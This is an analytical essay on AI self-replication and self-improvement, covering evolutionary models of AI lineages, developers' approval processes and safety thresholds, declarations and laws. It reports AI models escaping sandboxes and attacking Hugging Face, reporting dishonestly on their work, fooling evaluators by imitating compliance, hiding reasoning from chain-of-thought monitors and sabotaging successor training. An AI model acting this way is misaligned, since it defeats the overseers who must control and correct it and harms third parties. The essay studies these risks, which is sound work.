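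The two sides agree more than their papers' titles suggest. Boudry and Friederich concede that highly capable AI systems would be a grave danger if they "went feral", meaning that they reproduced by themselves without human supervision. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry make nearly the same distinction in *Evolvable AI*, between "breeder" scenarios, where people set the goals and control reproduction, and "ecosystem" scenarios, where selection arises from an open environment. Boudry thinks they overstate how close ecosystem scenarios are. In their *Reply to Boudry* (2026), they appeal to the precautionary principle, under which a lack of certainty is no excuse for delaying affordable protection against serious harm.

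That principle is a reason to take precautions but not evidence of how near the danger is. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, add that regulators would need a way to measure when a system has become evolvable enough to need controls.

In the replication tests, agents copied weights without changing them, which suggests that a feral population of this kind could grow without evolving very far. Its prompts, harnesses and notes could still vary, and copies could inherit them. Selection seems most likely to begin with these, because changing them takes almost no resources, and the notes in Zhou and Freeman's work already improved performance from one generation to the next. For the weights to evolve, agents would also need to be able to fine-tune models on the hardware they find.

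### A model of human and AI coevolution

In *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, Lo and Zhao (2026) ask when natural selection would favour AI systems that help people. They count one cycle of training and deployment as an AI generation. If each cycle takes three months to a year, 25 to 120 AI generations pass within one human generation. At Anthropic's recent pace of one Opus release every 71 days, there would be about 130 to 150.

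In the model, each instance either uses some of its resources to serve people or uses them all to spread itself. Helping people therefore slows a lineage's growth in normal times. Occasionally a shock, such as a failure of shared weights or infrastructure, hits all of the lineage's instances at once, and only those that someone restores survive. If people prefer to restore the instances that helped them, helping improves the lineage's chance of surviving a shock. Selection can then favour a lineage in which some instances help, even though those instances spread more slowly.

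Let p be the chance of a shock in each generation and c the share of its resources that an instance gives up by helping. People restore a helpful instance with probability s and a self-directed one with probability 1 − s. Let a be the lineage's ability to restore itself, as a fraction of people's ability to restore it. If people offer no other reward, the share of helpful behaviour that selection favours is

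p / c − (1 − p) × (1 − s + a) / (2s − 1)

with a minimum of 0 and a maximum of 1. The table uses a 5% chance of a shock and a 10% cost of helping.

| Chance that people restore a helpful instance (s) | Lineage's ability to restore itself (a) | Helpful share that selection favours |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0 | 50% |
| 90% | 0 | 38% |
| 90% | 0.1 | 26% |
| 90% | 0.3 | 3% |
| 90% | 0.4 | 0% |

If people restore helpful and selfish AI lineages equally often, selection favours no helpfulness at all. This is true even if AI systems depend on people, or if helpful systems make people richer and better able to support AI, because selfish lineages would share that benefit without helping.

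Lo and Zhao conclude that the conditions for helpfulness can gradually disappear. Lineages may learn to restore themselves, or there may be so many instances that people can restore only a small fraction of them. People may also stop checking which systems deserve help, since checking takes effort and everyone shares the benefits. Even where selection favours some helpful behaviour, there may be too little of it for the human population to survive. A lineage that cannot restore itself is less dangerous in this respect, because it declines along with the people it depends on.

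Direct control helps only within limits. In one example, evaluators misjudge one system in ten and restrict the spread of those they judge selfish. If the restriction cuts a system's new instances by 10%, selfish systems still have the advantage. At 30%, selection favours systems that actually comply. At 90%, it favours selfish systems that spend resources on looking compliant. Very harsh penalties favour imitation because evaluators sometimes penalise compliant systems by mistake but never penalise a good imitation.

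The number of AI generations matters most once control ends. Suppose helping uses 5% of an instance's resources, shocks are rare and people no longer favour helpful systems. The ratio of the fully helpful type to the selfish type then falls to about 8% of its starting value after 50 AI generations, and to about 0.2% after 120. All 120 generations could pass within one human generation.

Selection is much slower in other cases. In three examples, the population typically needed 600 to 2,200 AI generations, or 12 to 45 human generations, to get near the mix that selection favours. Developers would redesign their AI systems many times in that period and could change a system's behaviour in a single generation. The paper acknowledges that its model leaves out selection by the organisations that develop and deploy AI, which is the main point of the breeding objection. The paper's model is therefore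 more informative about a future in which AI systems spread without those organisations than about the present.

The results of Lo and Zhao's model also depend heavily on values nobody has measured. They tried 400,000 random combinations of illustrative values, and selection favoured enough helpfulness for human survival in 2.4% of them. When they assumed more frequent shocks, less burdensome helping, more accurate restoration and a lower survival requirement, the share rose to 99.7%. They warn against reading either figure as the probability of coexistence.

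### Populations of copyable minds

Long before language models could write software, the economist Robin Hanson considered how copying would affect a population. In *The Age of Em* (2016), he imagined a society of emulations, detailed computer simulations of particular human brains. Employers could copy the best workers as often as they liked, so most emulations would descend from fewer than a thousand people. Competition between copies would push wages down towards the cost of running a copy. Hanson also described copies that exist for one task and then end, much as subagents do today.

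Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom argued in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (2021) that copying could compress centuries of human population growth into a fraction of a lifetime. A human takes nine months to gestate and many years to grow up, whereas a copied mind is an adult immediately. Fast copying also makes minds easy to replace, so owners would have an economic reason to delete older ones and give their hardware to more productive ones. If every copy had the same claim to votes or public support as a person, whoever made the most copies could overwhelm any system that shares these things equally.

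Both works treat hardware and income as the main limits, and recent growth in computing makes their scenarios less remote. In *From AGI to ASI*, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) multiply yearly gains of 1.5-fold in computing power per dollar, 2.5-fold in investment and 3-fold in the efficiency of algorithms. This gives a combined yearly gain of about 11-fold, which they round down to 10. If this continued for ten years, developers could run 10 billion instances for every one they can run today, which is more than the number of people alive. Ten more years of such growth in investment is a strong assumption, and developers might also use much of the gain for larger models instead of more copies.

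Neither calculation shows that the copies would be minds in the moral sense. *Futures with Digital Minds* (Caviola and Saad, 2025) reports a survey of 67 researchers, forecasters and other specialists about digital minds, defined as computer systems capable of subjective experience. The median respondent gave a 20% chance that such a system would exist by 2030 and a 50% chance by 2050. Assuming that the first one was a machine-learning system created by 2040, the median forecast was that within five years digital minds would together have as much capacity for welfare (for their lives to go well or badly) as one billion humans.

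Growing from one mind to a billion in five years takes 30 doublings, or one every two months. This is much faster than the world's computing capacity has been growing. The forecast makes more sense if the first digital mind is a popular model with many instances already running. Li and Bye's estimate for the most capable models implies 33 to 167 million agents running at once on hardware from 2025 to 2027. If each had a human capacity for welfare, the total would need only about three to five more doublings to reach a billion, or roughly two to four years at nine months per doubling.

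In the forecast, the pace of copying is therefore much more certain than whether any such system would have experiences, or whether each conversation, instance or set of weights should count as one mind. Caviola and Saad also caution that their sample probably includes too many people who already consider digital minds likely or important.

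## What a developer's permission covers

Developers usually split the question of whether a model may copy or improve itself into separate decisions about whether to start instances, spend computing power, let a model write training code or data, begin a training run, use the result internally, and release it. Engineers settle some of these questions once and leave the rest to software, while senior executives consider every major release. The leading developers have thresholds for self-improvement, but by April 2025 they had stopped treating the ability to self-replicate as an automatic reason for stricter safeguards.

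### Six decisions

| Decision | Who usually makes it | How often |
|---|---|---|
| Start more instances | Engineers, who set the scheduler's rules and limits | Once, then by default |
| Spend computing power | Executives divide it among teams, and staff spend their team's share | From time to time, then by default within the budget |
| Let a model write training code or data | The researcher or engineer in charge of the work | For each task, with a further check before staff merge the code |
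| Begin a training run | Research leaders for large runs, individual researchers for small ones | Each time for large runs |
| Use the new model internally | Research, safety and security staff | Once per model, often in stages |
| Release it | Top executives, on the advice of safety staff | Once per major model, often by default for minor versions |

Releases have the most formal process. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), an internal Safety Advisory Group reviews a model's test results and safeguards and makes a recommendation. Company leaders can accept or reject it, and a board committee oversees them. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer make the final decision. Every three to six months they approve a Risk Report, which assesses the dangers of the company's models and whether the benefits justify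 them. If the case for going ahead depends heavily on other companies' models being risky anyway, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps oversee Anthropic, must also approve it.

Approval of one model can also cover many minor successors. OpenAI, for example, ordinarily requires no extra safety measures for a model that it distils, fine-tunes or compresses from one below its "High" risk level, unless it has reason to expect a significant gain in ability.

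Internal use can begin with less outside scrutiny. Anthropic has 30 days to publish an analysis after it determines that an internal model poses significantly greater risks of sabotage or automated research than earlier models, so the model may already be in use when the analysis appears. OpenAI introduced a mandatory alignment evaluation for its Astra model before wider internal use.

Developers mostly permit the use of computing power through standing budgets. The programmer Willison (2026) describes an OpenAI chart in which the median researcher's daily spending on AI rises from almost nothing in February to roughly $600 in late August. A manager is unlikely to have approved each run behind that spending.

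Permission to start an instance does not include permission to copy the weights elsewhere. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* lists approval by several people among its protections for unreleased weights. An engineer may be allowed to start hundreds of instances on the company's servers but still need colleagues' approval to access the weights.

A developer can also withdraw permission partway through. OpenAI reports in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold in August while staff did smaller runs to test the model's behaviour and their safeguards.

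A company that let AI agents take over every step would have recursive self-improvement, even though none of the six decisions is a decision to pursue it. OpenAI writes that it should not pursue the fully autonomous form until doing so is safe. In its September report on research acceleration, OpenAI adds that whether to proceed must depend on human control and on "informed democratic choices", but it does not name anyone who would make those choices. The Decoder's *OpenAI says entirely automating everything is not the future we want* reports that Altman and Pachocki have called for an international body that could slow frontier development.

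### When events outrun the approval

Anthropic reports that its agents already delegate hours of work to other agents. If a company lets an agent launch subagents without limit, and each agent launches ten more, the fourth round alone will have 10,000 subagents, and no agent will have broken an instruction. The subagents can share model instances that are already running, so whether new instances start depends on a different permission. If the scheduler adds instances whenever demand rises, the agents' requests will cause it to add more, although the engineer who set that rule was probably thinking of customers.

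The company presumably permitted as many subagents as the task needs. That leaves the agent to judge the number, which may be fine for fixing a slow internet connection but much less so for a research project that could always use more work. A maximum number, a budget or an end date would make the limit clear.

An engineer who approves code without reading all of it has permitted the change but may not know what it does. This is a practical problem at Anthropic, where human review has become a bottleneck. An automated Claude reviewer now reads proposed changes before staff merge them. Anthropic tested this reviewer on past changes and found that it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind earlier incidents on the company's chatbot site. The checks in place at the time had missed all of those bugs, so this is a real gain, but the reviewer would still have missed about two thirds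 of them.

Bugs are accidents, but if a model deliberately hid something in the code that trains its successor, a reviewing model from the same family might miss it or cooperate. Anthropic's policy covers this danger, since it mentions models with the opportunity to manipulate how their successors are trained. If code is hidden this way, the engineer has approved only the purpose of the change, and only later tests of the successor can show whether the code did anything else.

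In July 2026 an unreleased OpenAI model went far beyond a test the company was running. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, quoted in Fortune's *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has* (2026), says that it exploited an unknown flaw in OpenAI's code, got onto the open internet and attacked another company. The target was Hugging Face, which hosts open-weight models. OpenAI had permitted the model, the computing power and the test, but not the attack, so a developer's approval of a project evidently does not cover every step a model takes to finish it.

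OpenAI has since made some permissions conditional on what happens during the work. It now monitors all reinforcement learning and evaluations that use tools, for models at or above the level of its Sol model. If the system detects a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it alerts the safety, security and research teams. They are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, whereas under an ordinary approval the work continues until somebody objects. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds about 20% to the inference compute of the work it covers.

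Releasing an open-weight model is the last permission its developer gives. Under OpenAI's framework, publishing a model's weights can require a new safety review, and testers should allow for fine-tuning by outsiders. They have to do this before release because the developer cannot recall the weights afterwards. The developer can forbid self-replication in the licence, but that restrains only people who respect licences. In Palisade's tests, the researchers decided that Alibaba's Qwen models should copy themselves, and Alibaba had no say. After release, only the owners of the hardware can still refuse permission.

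### What the declarations forbid

The Future of Life Institute's *Asilomar AI Principles* (2017) came out of a conference of AI researchers in California. Principle 22 requires "strict safety and control measures" for AI systems "designed to recursively self-improve or self-replicate" in a way that could rapidly increase their quality or quantity.

This wording permits both activities if they are under control and, unusually, makes speed part of the test. The test would not cover slow self-replication. On a literal reading, it would also not cover a general-purpose model that copied itself when its developers had not designed it to.

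The Beijing statement from IDAIS is stricter. Its signatories want no AI system to be "able to" copy or improve itself "without explicit human approval and assistance". *AI Safety in China #13* reports that 24 experts signed it in March 2024, including the Turing Award winners Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Andrew Yao.

The word "explicit" in the rule seems to exclude permission by default, such as an unlimited right to launch copies that nobody discussed. The rule also requires "assistance", so approval alone is not enough. An agent that copied itself without human help would break the rule even if its developer had told it to, and so would one that built a successor while people only approved each stage. Because the rule covers what a model is "able to" do, a developer could break it with a model that never copies itself.

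The statement does not specify whose approval counts. A thief who ordered a stolen model to replicate, and helped it, would satisfy the wording. The signatories probably had responsible developers in mind, but the omission leaves a large gap for open-weight models.

To enforce the rule, they also proposed that governments register models and training runs above a certain size, and that developers be required to show convincingly, through tests or mathematical proofs, that their systems will not break it. Registration would give governments some information about successors produced by large training runs, but much less about copying, which needs no training run.

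Later statements have been narrower. The World Economic Forum (2025) gives "unauthorized self-replication" as an example of a behavioural red line. That wording no longer requires human assistance, so it would allow a developer to authorise a fully autonomous copy. When the IDAIS scientists met again in London in 2026, they concentrated on AI-enabled cyberattacks and biological misuse. Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026) mentions loss of control only as one of the broader challenges ahead. The scientists may have focused on the dangers that seemed most urgent without abandoning the Beijing position. None of these declarations is binding on developers.

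### Company thresholds for self-improvement

Developers' own frameworks are more specific. They define levels of ability and state what the company will do when a model reaches them.

| Threshold | What a model must be able to do | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High | Help as much as giving every researcher a strong mid-career research engineer as an assistant, compared with 2024 | Stronger security controls |
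| OpenAI, Critical | Work as a superhuman research scientist, or produce a new model generation in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months | Development stops until OpenAI has specified safeguards for this level |
| Anthropic, automated R&D | Replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost, or plausibly cause AI progress to double in speed | A published risk analysis, with outside review if Anthropic removes important information, and plans for better security and monitoring |

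OpenAI's speed test is met when "a generational model improvement" takes "1/5th the wall-clock time of equivalent progress in 2024" and this pace continues "sustainably for several months". OpenAI's example of a generational improvement is the step from its o1 model to o3. Its example of the faster pace is four weeks per generation, which implies about 20 weeks at the 2024 pace. OpenAI calls this test a lagging indicator and relies on the superhuman researcher as the earlier warning.

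The threshold still seems to be in force, though perhaps not for long. In August, Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) that OpenAI was rewriting the framework. Three months later, OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) still used the same levels. In passages Zvi quotes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, OpenAI rates GPT-6.2 Astra as High for self-improvement, the first model at that level that it has released to the public. The cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol did not reach that level. Zvi praises OpenAI for admitting that Astra did, but doubts that its extra monitoring and alignment checks would be enough when they were most needed.

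OpenAI's framework allows development of a model rated Critical to continue once suitable safeguards exist. In *Path to Astra*, OpenAI announced in September that Astra had reached the Critical level for cybersecurity, for which the framework also requires a halt until those safeguards are in place. OpenAI strengthened its safeguards and continued development, and it has since released GPT-6.2 Astra with the same rating. OpenAI sets the standard, judges whether it has met it, and gives itself permission to continue. It could do the same for a model rated Critical for self-improvement.

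The online essay *OpenAI’s red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* argues that the threshold is too permissive and impossible to measure. OpenAI has not defined a generational improvement or "several months". This matters because GPT-5.4 came out exactly four weeks after GPT-5.3-Codex, but few people would call it a new generation. The essay also notes that self-improvement was the only tracked risk in GPT-5.5's system card that no outside group had evaluated.

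The essay instead proposes halting development when an independent body finds that a model can complete two-month tasks half the time, on METR's measure. If two months means about 335 working hours, the trend described earlier would reach that threshold around September 2027. The threshold would be clearer than "generational improvement" but hard to measure. According to METR, Claude Mythos Preview, at 16 hours, was already near the top of what METR's tasks could measure.

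Anthropic's threshold is lower, at twice the normal speed instead of five times. This speed refers to progress in AI's overall abilities, not the output per researcher. In the company's example, normal progress multiplies computing power by 3 and algorithmic efficiency by 3 in a year, for a combined factor of 9. Doubling the speed would fit two years of progress into one, for a factor of 9 × 9 = 81.

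Several conditions make the threshold harder to reach than it first appears. Progress must be twice as fast as Anthropic would expect without much help from AI, and also twice the fastest rate it has seen over at least three model generations without such help. Automation must plausibly be a substantial cause, and the trend must seem likely to speed progress up further. In July 2026 Anthropic clarified that the threshold does not apply if overall progress is steady or slowing, even if AI makes it dramatically faster than it would otherwise be. If growth in computing power slowed and AI systems doing research made up the difference, Anthropic could therefore depend on them heavily without crossing the threshold.

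METR estimated that progress at Anthropic had become 1.9 times as fast, which is just short of the threshold, though the estimate's statistical range extends well above it. METR's baseline also differs slightly from the policy's, because AI was already providing some help before October 2025. The figures are so close that whether Anthropic has crossed its threshold is largely a matter of judgement.

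Anthropic had already met this problem with a lower threshold, which its 2025 policy set for models that could fully automate entry-level AI research. On 10 February 2026, it decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached that threshold, but wrote that confidently ruling it out was becoming "increasingly difficult" (Anthropic, 2026). Two weeks later it published a complete rewrite of the policy, and the current version has no threshold for entry-level research. Anthropic still has to assess the risk of sabotage by models with extensive access to sensitive work, which was part of what the old threshold required. It also concedes that earlier, more easily measured thresholds might be sensible.

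According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Anthropic originally committed to pause if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level. It now promises to delay a highly capable model only in certain situations, for instance if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, or that every competitor that will has strong safety measures. It can still choose to pause at other times. OpenAI allows itself to weaken its safeguards if a rival releases an equally dangerous model without comparable safeguards. It would have to announce the change, keep its protections stronger than the rival's, and judge that overall risk would not meaningfully rise.

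Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework has similar thresholds. In the September 2025 version, they cover models that have substantially accelerated AI progress and models that could fully automate the work of any Google team that improves AI.

### Whether companies relaxed their replication thresholds

Live in the Future's *AI Self-Replication Jumped from 6% to 81% in One Year* accuses Anthropic and OpenAI of loosening their rules on self-replication in the same twelve months that success rates rose in Palisade's tests. The companies' documents confirm that they loosened the rules, but mostly before those twelve months.

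Anthropic's first policy, from 2023, required stricter safeguards for models capable of autonomous replication and adaptation. In October 2024 the company replaced this requirement with a "checkpoint". If a model reached it, Anthropic would run more tests and prepare stronger safeguards faster, but would not automatically have to apply them. Anthropic said the original threshold had been a stopgap while it learned more about the threats, and that replication at that level did not justify the stricter standard. None of the current policy's thresholds is for replication.

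In April 2025, OpenAI changed its framework, which had tracked "model autonomy", including replication and self-improvement. The new version kept self-improvement as a tracked category, with thresholds and required safeguards, but moved replication to a list of research topics. This was a demotion for replication, because reaching a research category does not by itself block a release. Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (2025) presented the change as an addition, since the research categories were new.

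OpenAI said the threat was not yet understood well enough to track. The research category covers the ability to "survive, replicate, resist shutdown", gain resources and commit crimes that together cause severe harm. The company left open the possibility of tracking the threat again.

Google DeepMind also dropped a replication threshold from the February 2025 version of its framework. The May 2024 version had one for models that could acquire resources and use them to run more copies of themselves on rented hardware.

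All three changes came before May 2025, when Anthropic released the model that scored 6% in Palisade's trials. Only Anthropic's rewrite of February 2026 falls within the twelve months, and by then replication had long since stopped being an automatic trigger. The article's text correctly dates the checkpoint to late 2024, which contradicts its opening claim. The documents do not support the claim that companies relaxed their thresholds as their models approached them. A fairer criticism is that companies removed the thresholds when models were poor at replication and did not restore them when models became good at it.

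The change is defensible because a model that can copy itself onto a poorly protected machine is dangerous mainly if it can also break in, hide and obtain money or chips, and companies test some of those abilities under cybersecurity. But OpenAI defines the replication risk to exclude harm that relies on its tracked abilities, so the category covers only the remaining harm. If the danger comes entirely from combining self-copying with other abilities, no single threshold clearly covers it.

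### Instructions to models and limits on users

Developers also try to teach models what they may do. In its January 2026 constitution for Claude, Anthropic asks the model not to copy itself out of its developers' control or evade monitoring. It also asks Claude not to influence the training of any AI model, including itself, in ways that the people it works for have prohibited or would prohibit if asked.

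The last condition helps with the agent with no stated limit on subagents, because the model has to consider what the company would want as well as what the company wrote down. This is weaker than a cap in software, since it works only if the model judges correctly what the company would want and acts on that judgment. Anthropic's policy also has AI systems search the logs of its development work for training processes or data that do not fit the constitution.

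Anthropic has also tried to limit how customers use Claude to build frontier models. Its terms already forbade using Claude to develop competing models. According to the system card for Claude Fable 5, which Willison quotes, the company went further in June 2026 by making the model less effective at requests such as building pre-training systems or designing AI chips. These limits were to be invisible to users, unlike those on biology and cybersecurity. The company planned to alter prompts, adjust the model's internal activity or use lightly retrained weights, and expected to affect about 0.03% of traffic.

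Researchers objected strongly, and Anthropic walked the policy back. Users who don't know they are getting worse answers can't correct for them or go elsewhere, and a false alarm could spoil legitimate work without the user noticing. A visible refusal would have restricted the same requests while letting users know.

Jeremy Howard, an AI researcher whom Willison also quotes, raised a different objection, that Anthropic would let itself use the best model for frontier research while hindering everyone else. He argued that if Anthropic wanted to slow recursive self-improvement, it should instead bar itself from using its top model for this work and give others access, because the frontier would then stop advancing "by definition".

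That conclusion does not follow, because a competitor could use the model to build a better one and advance the frontier. Howard's argument about power is stronger. Restricting only outsiders does not slow the leading company, and it widens that company's lead. Howard does not want a slowdown and would rather open the technology to everyone.

### What the law requires

California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53) requires the largest developers to publish and follow a safety framework. The framework must cover catastrophic risks from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around its developer's oversight. Developers must also send the state summaries of their assessments of these risks, normally every three months. Internal use matters for successors because a company may use a model to help build the next one long before any customer sees the first.

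The European Union's AI Act has a Code of Practice that companies can follow to show that they comply. Its main obligations concern models that companies put on the EU market, so a model that stays inside a laboratory may fall outside them. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote to satisfy both California and the EU, applies its risk process to models deployed externally. It includes internal deployment only in some cases, where a model might circumvent oversight.

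OpenAI defines loss of control there as the "inability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". This includes a model that evades its developer's controls, or that acts on its own in ways that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did them. A model that copied itself to a stranger's server without permission would plausibly qualify, while a copy the developer had ordered and could switch off would not. OpenAI's list of causes mentions self-improvement twice and never self-replication, although Recital 110 of the AI Act names self-replication as a risk. The closest example OpenAI gives, in its highest risk tier, is a model that can acquire resources and expand its capacity against active countermeasures.

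Neither law requires a developer to ask the state before it lets a model copy itself or build a successor. Both rely heavily on procedures companies design, and GovAI notes that company frameworks served as a foundation for the two laws and for New York's RAISE Act. A company's choice of threshold can therefore have legal effect. In California, a developer has to act on a replication threshold only if it has published one.

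## Whether permission keeps the pace under human control

Copies of a model can appear within minutes and successors every couple of months, but in the ordinary case a person or a company has to allow both. OpenAI stresses that people still decide whether to "scale, pause, or deploy systems", as Fortune (2026) quotes the company. Spelled out, the reassuring argument has four premises:

1. Copying at scale needs computing power that the developer controls.
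2. A much better successor needs a training run that the developer must approve.
3. The people who approve it understand what they are approving.
4. They are free to refuse.

The developer's permission would be unnecessary if copies could spread on other people's chips, or if a model could improve greatly without a large training run. Even where permission was required, it would give people little control over the pace if those approving a model did not understand it or could not realistically refuse.

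### Whether the developer controls the computing power

This premise is sound for a closed model that stays on its developer's servers. The model cannot run more copies than the company's chips can hold, and staff can switch the copies off. According to Inc. Russia, OpenAI has a system called Control Room that tracks the computing jobs its models run inside the company and lets staff stop them quickly.

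Most of the world's chips belong to someone other than the model's developer. Epoch AI's counts imply that OpenAI had about 8% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. Other companies and governments held most of the rest, and they too can refuse to run a model. So someone usually controls the hardware a model runs on, but often it isn't the developer, and for an open-weight model it hardly ever is.

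How much control the developer keeps depends on where the extra copies run. If agents steal access keys from a model's paying customers, the extra copies still run on the provider's chips, so the provider can stop them all by cancelling the keys. Nobody can stop every copy this way if an open-weight model runs on hijacked servers, or if a thief or an agent has copied closed weights out of the company. Criminals already hijack computers to mine cryptocurrency, which Crawley and Tanaka treat as a precedent.

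Amodei warned in September 2026 that a swarm of agents might be able to take over the entire internet with a persistent botnet within 6 to 12 months. He was imagining a swarm more capable than the one that attacked Hugging Face and just as poorly aligned. Such a botnet could do a lot of damage, but household devices are poor hosts for large models. To run many copies of a leading model, a swarm would have to take over data-centre GPUs, and the owners would probably notice someone else using their expensive chips.

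For the most capable closed models, the premise therefore holds as long as nobody steals the weights, and preventing theft takes constant effort. After Anthropic delayed its next training run and moved staff to security, they found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving itself*. Many of these were presumably minor, but there seems to have been a lot left to fix.

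### Whether a better successor needs an approved training run

A main training run uses so many chips for so long that nobody is likely to start one at a large company without approval. But refusing main runs would not have stopped recent progress. Most of OpenAI's gains between 2023 and late 2025 came from post-training and reasoning, so a company that blocked every new main run after GPT-4 might still have got much of the way to GPT-5.2.

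OpenAI has partly closed this gap by asking for approval at more points. Before certain reinforcement learning runs that it expects to make a model significantly more capable, it now prepares a safety case, a documented argument that the run is safe enough to go ahead. In Business Today's *‘No amount of US pressure should justify recklessness’*, Altman explains that earlier company frameworks dealt mainly with finished models, while some of the risk now arises during development.

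Improvements too small to count as significant can still add up. Ten changes that each make a model 10% better at a task make it about 2.6 times as good at that task. Changes to the harness don't need a training run.

Permission for one main training run can also cover a series of successors. OpenAI scrapped the release of GPT-6.1 Astra because of alignment problems but hoped to do more reinforcement learning on the same base model, according to thezvi's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*. The company could reject one model and work on another without deciding again whether to create the base model.

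The best evidence for this premise is that some of the largest recent jumps in ability depended on better base models. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits, Warns Of Major Breakthroughs* reports that OpenAI saw transformative abilities in mathematics and cybersecurity once log-perplexity, its measure of how well a base model predicts text, fell below 0.8. Pachocki expects more new abilities between 0.68 and 0.7 but doesn't know what they will be. A company can therefore hold back important abilities by refusing the next main run, but if it approves the run, it does so without knowing which abilities will emerge.

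### Whether the people approving understand what they approve

In *An Alien Mind*, Pachocki (2026) calls large training runs experiments and admits that their results sometimes surprise OpenAI. People also struggle to keep up with the work that goes into a run. Anthropic reports that human code review has become a bottleneck as AI produces more code. In December 2026, the UK AI Security Institute reported that frontier models are becoming harder to monitor.

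OpenAI checks its models' behavior mainly through chain-of-thought monitoring. Researchers or other models read the intermediate steps a reasoning model writes before it answers, looking for signs of bad intentions. OpenAI rewards the result and tries not to reward or punish the steps, so that training gives the model no direct reason to leave a bad plan out of them.

Pachocki says the company can rely on this less and less. Models now mix their reasoning with messages to people, other AI systems and tools, and developers have to supervise many of those messages. Models are also getting better at manipulating their own reasoning, and stronger base models can do more without writing their reasoning down. He hopes to compensate with monitors that read the network's internal activity, but expects that too little confidence in monitoring will hold back AI progress increasingly often.

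Approvers may not need to understand everything. Doctors prescribe some drugs without knowing exactly how they work, because trials have shown that the benefits outweigh the harms. Similarly, tests of GPT-6.1 Astra showed that the model was less honest than its predecessor about what it had done and more likely to push ahead without asking, which was enough for OpenAI to refuse approval.

The comparison with drugs fails if a model recognises a test and behaves better during it. Pachocki expects models to get better at noticing when someone is evaluating them. The GPT-6.1 case shows that testers can catch a flaw that appears in tests, but we can't learn much from it about flaws that don't.

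### How one model's flaws could reach the next

Misunderstanding a model matters more if that model helps build its successor. Anthropic warns that the rare misalignment in today's models could compound with each generation, becoming more frequent and less understood until people lose control. A model could pass misalignment to its successor in several ways.

| Route | How a flaw could pass to the successor | What could interrupt it |
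|---|---|---|
| Weights | Developers train the old weights further and keep whatever the tests missed | Training from scratch |
| Training data | The old model writes examples that contain its own errors or habits | Data from other sources |
| Grading | The old model scores the new one's answers and rewards behaviour it wrongly approves of | Human graders or an unrelated model |
| Code | The old model puts a bug, or a deliberate change, into the training software | Independent review |
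| Testing | The old model checks the new one and misses faults that both share | Outside testers |

Grading is already a practical concern because AI usually does the grading when developers train models to follow a set of principles. Suppose a grader scores confident answers slightly higher than accurate ones. The successor learns to sound confident, and if it later becomes the grader, it may reward confidence even more. A new main training run would replace the model's weights but could keep the same grader.

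Whether a flaw grows depends on how much of it people remove each time. Let f be the share of a model's actions that show the flaw, m the factor by which building the next model multiplies it, and c the fraction that people then find and remove. After n generations, the share is approximately

f × (m × (1 − c))^n

A flaw that affects one action in a thousand and grows by half in each generation (m = 1.5) would affect almost 6% of actions after ten generations if nobody removed any of it. If people removed half of it in each generation, it would shrink to about one action in 18,000. To make it shrink at all, they would have to remove more than a third of it each time. These values are invented, but at the recent pace of Opus releases, ten generations would take just under two years.

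Testing also removes some kinds of flaws more than others. If a model has 100 flaws, and tests catch 90% of one half but only 10% of the other, 5 of the easily detected flaws and 45 of the hard ones remain. Nine in ten of the flaws that could reach the successor are then the kind the tests usually miss, so the successor would look much cleaner than it was.

Decline isn't inevitable. Pachocki says that GPT-6 Astra was significantly better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol, and that GPT-6.1 Astra was then less well aligned than GPT-6 Astra. Anthropic thinks that well-aligned models might discover better alignment methods than people have, or might be wise enough to stop if they couldn't. That would be very good, but it depends on the models being well aligned before they take over the work.

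### Whether the approvers are free to refuse

Developers sometimes withhold permission. Besides scrapping GPT-6.1 Astra, OpenAI paused training and testing of its most capable models in September after an agent got out of its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that the company says this came "at a real competitive cost". Anthropic postponed its next main run, although no safety incident had forced it to, and will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied by January.

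These refusals did little to set OpenAI back, though. GPT-6 Astra was less than a month old when OpenAI cancelled its replacement, and GPT-6.2 Astra came out about two months after GPT-6 Astra, which is close to OpenAI's usual interval. The cancellation seems to have changed which model came next more than how soon it came.

Refusing to join the race is much harder. Pachocki writes that OpenAI directs its research towards recursive self-improvement because it sees no other way to remain at the frontier. He adds that he doesn't necessarily think the field as a whole should greatly accelerate this research. A senior figure at a leading company is helping to speed up research he might prefer to see slowed, because he expects it to go ahead anyway. That is strong evidence against the fourth premise. When OpenAI slowed down in August, PYMNTS reported it under the headline *OpenAI Slams the Brakes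 as Meta Floors the Gas*.

Governments have added to the pressure. President Trump rejected calls for a slowdown in September, saying that "whoever wins AI, wins". China's leader, Xi Jinping, dismissed Amodei's proposal as a "Cold War playbook", according to Alberto in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. The two governments have since cooperated a little. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) welcomes steps towards a hotline between them for reporting AI incidents, which is useful but falls far short of an agreement on pace.

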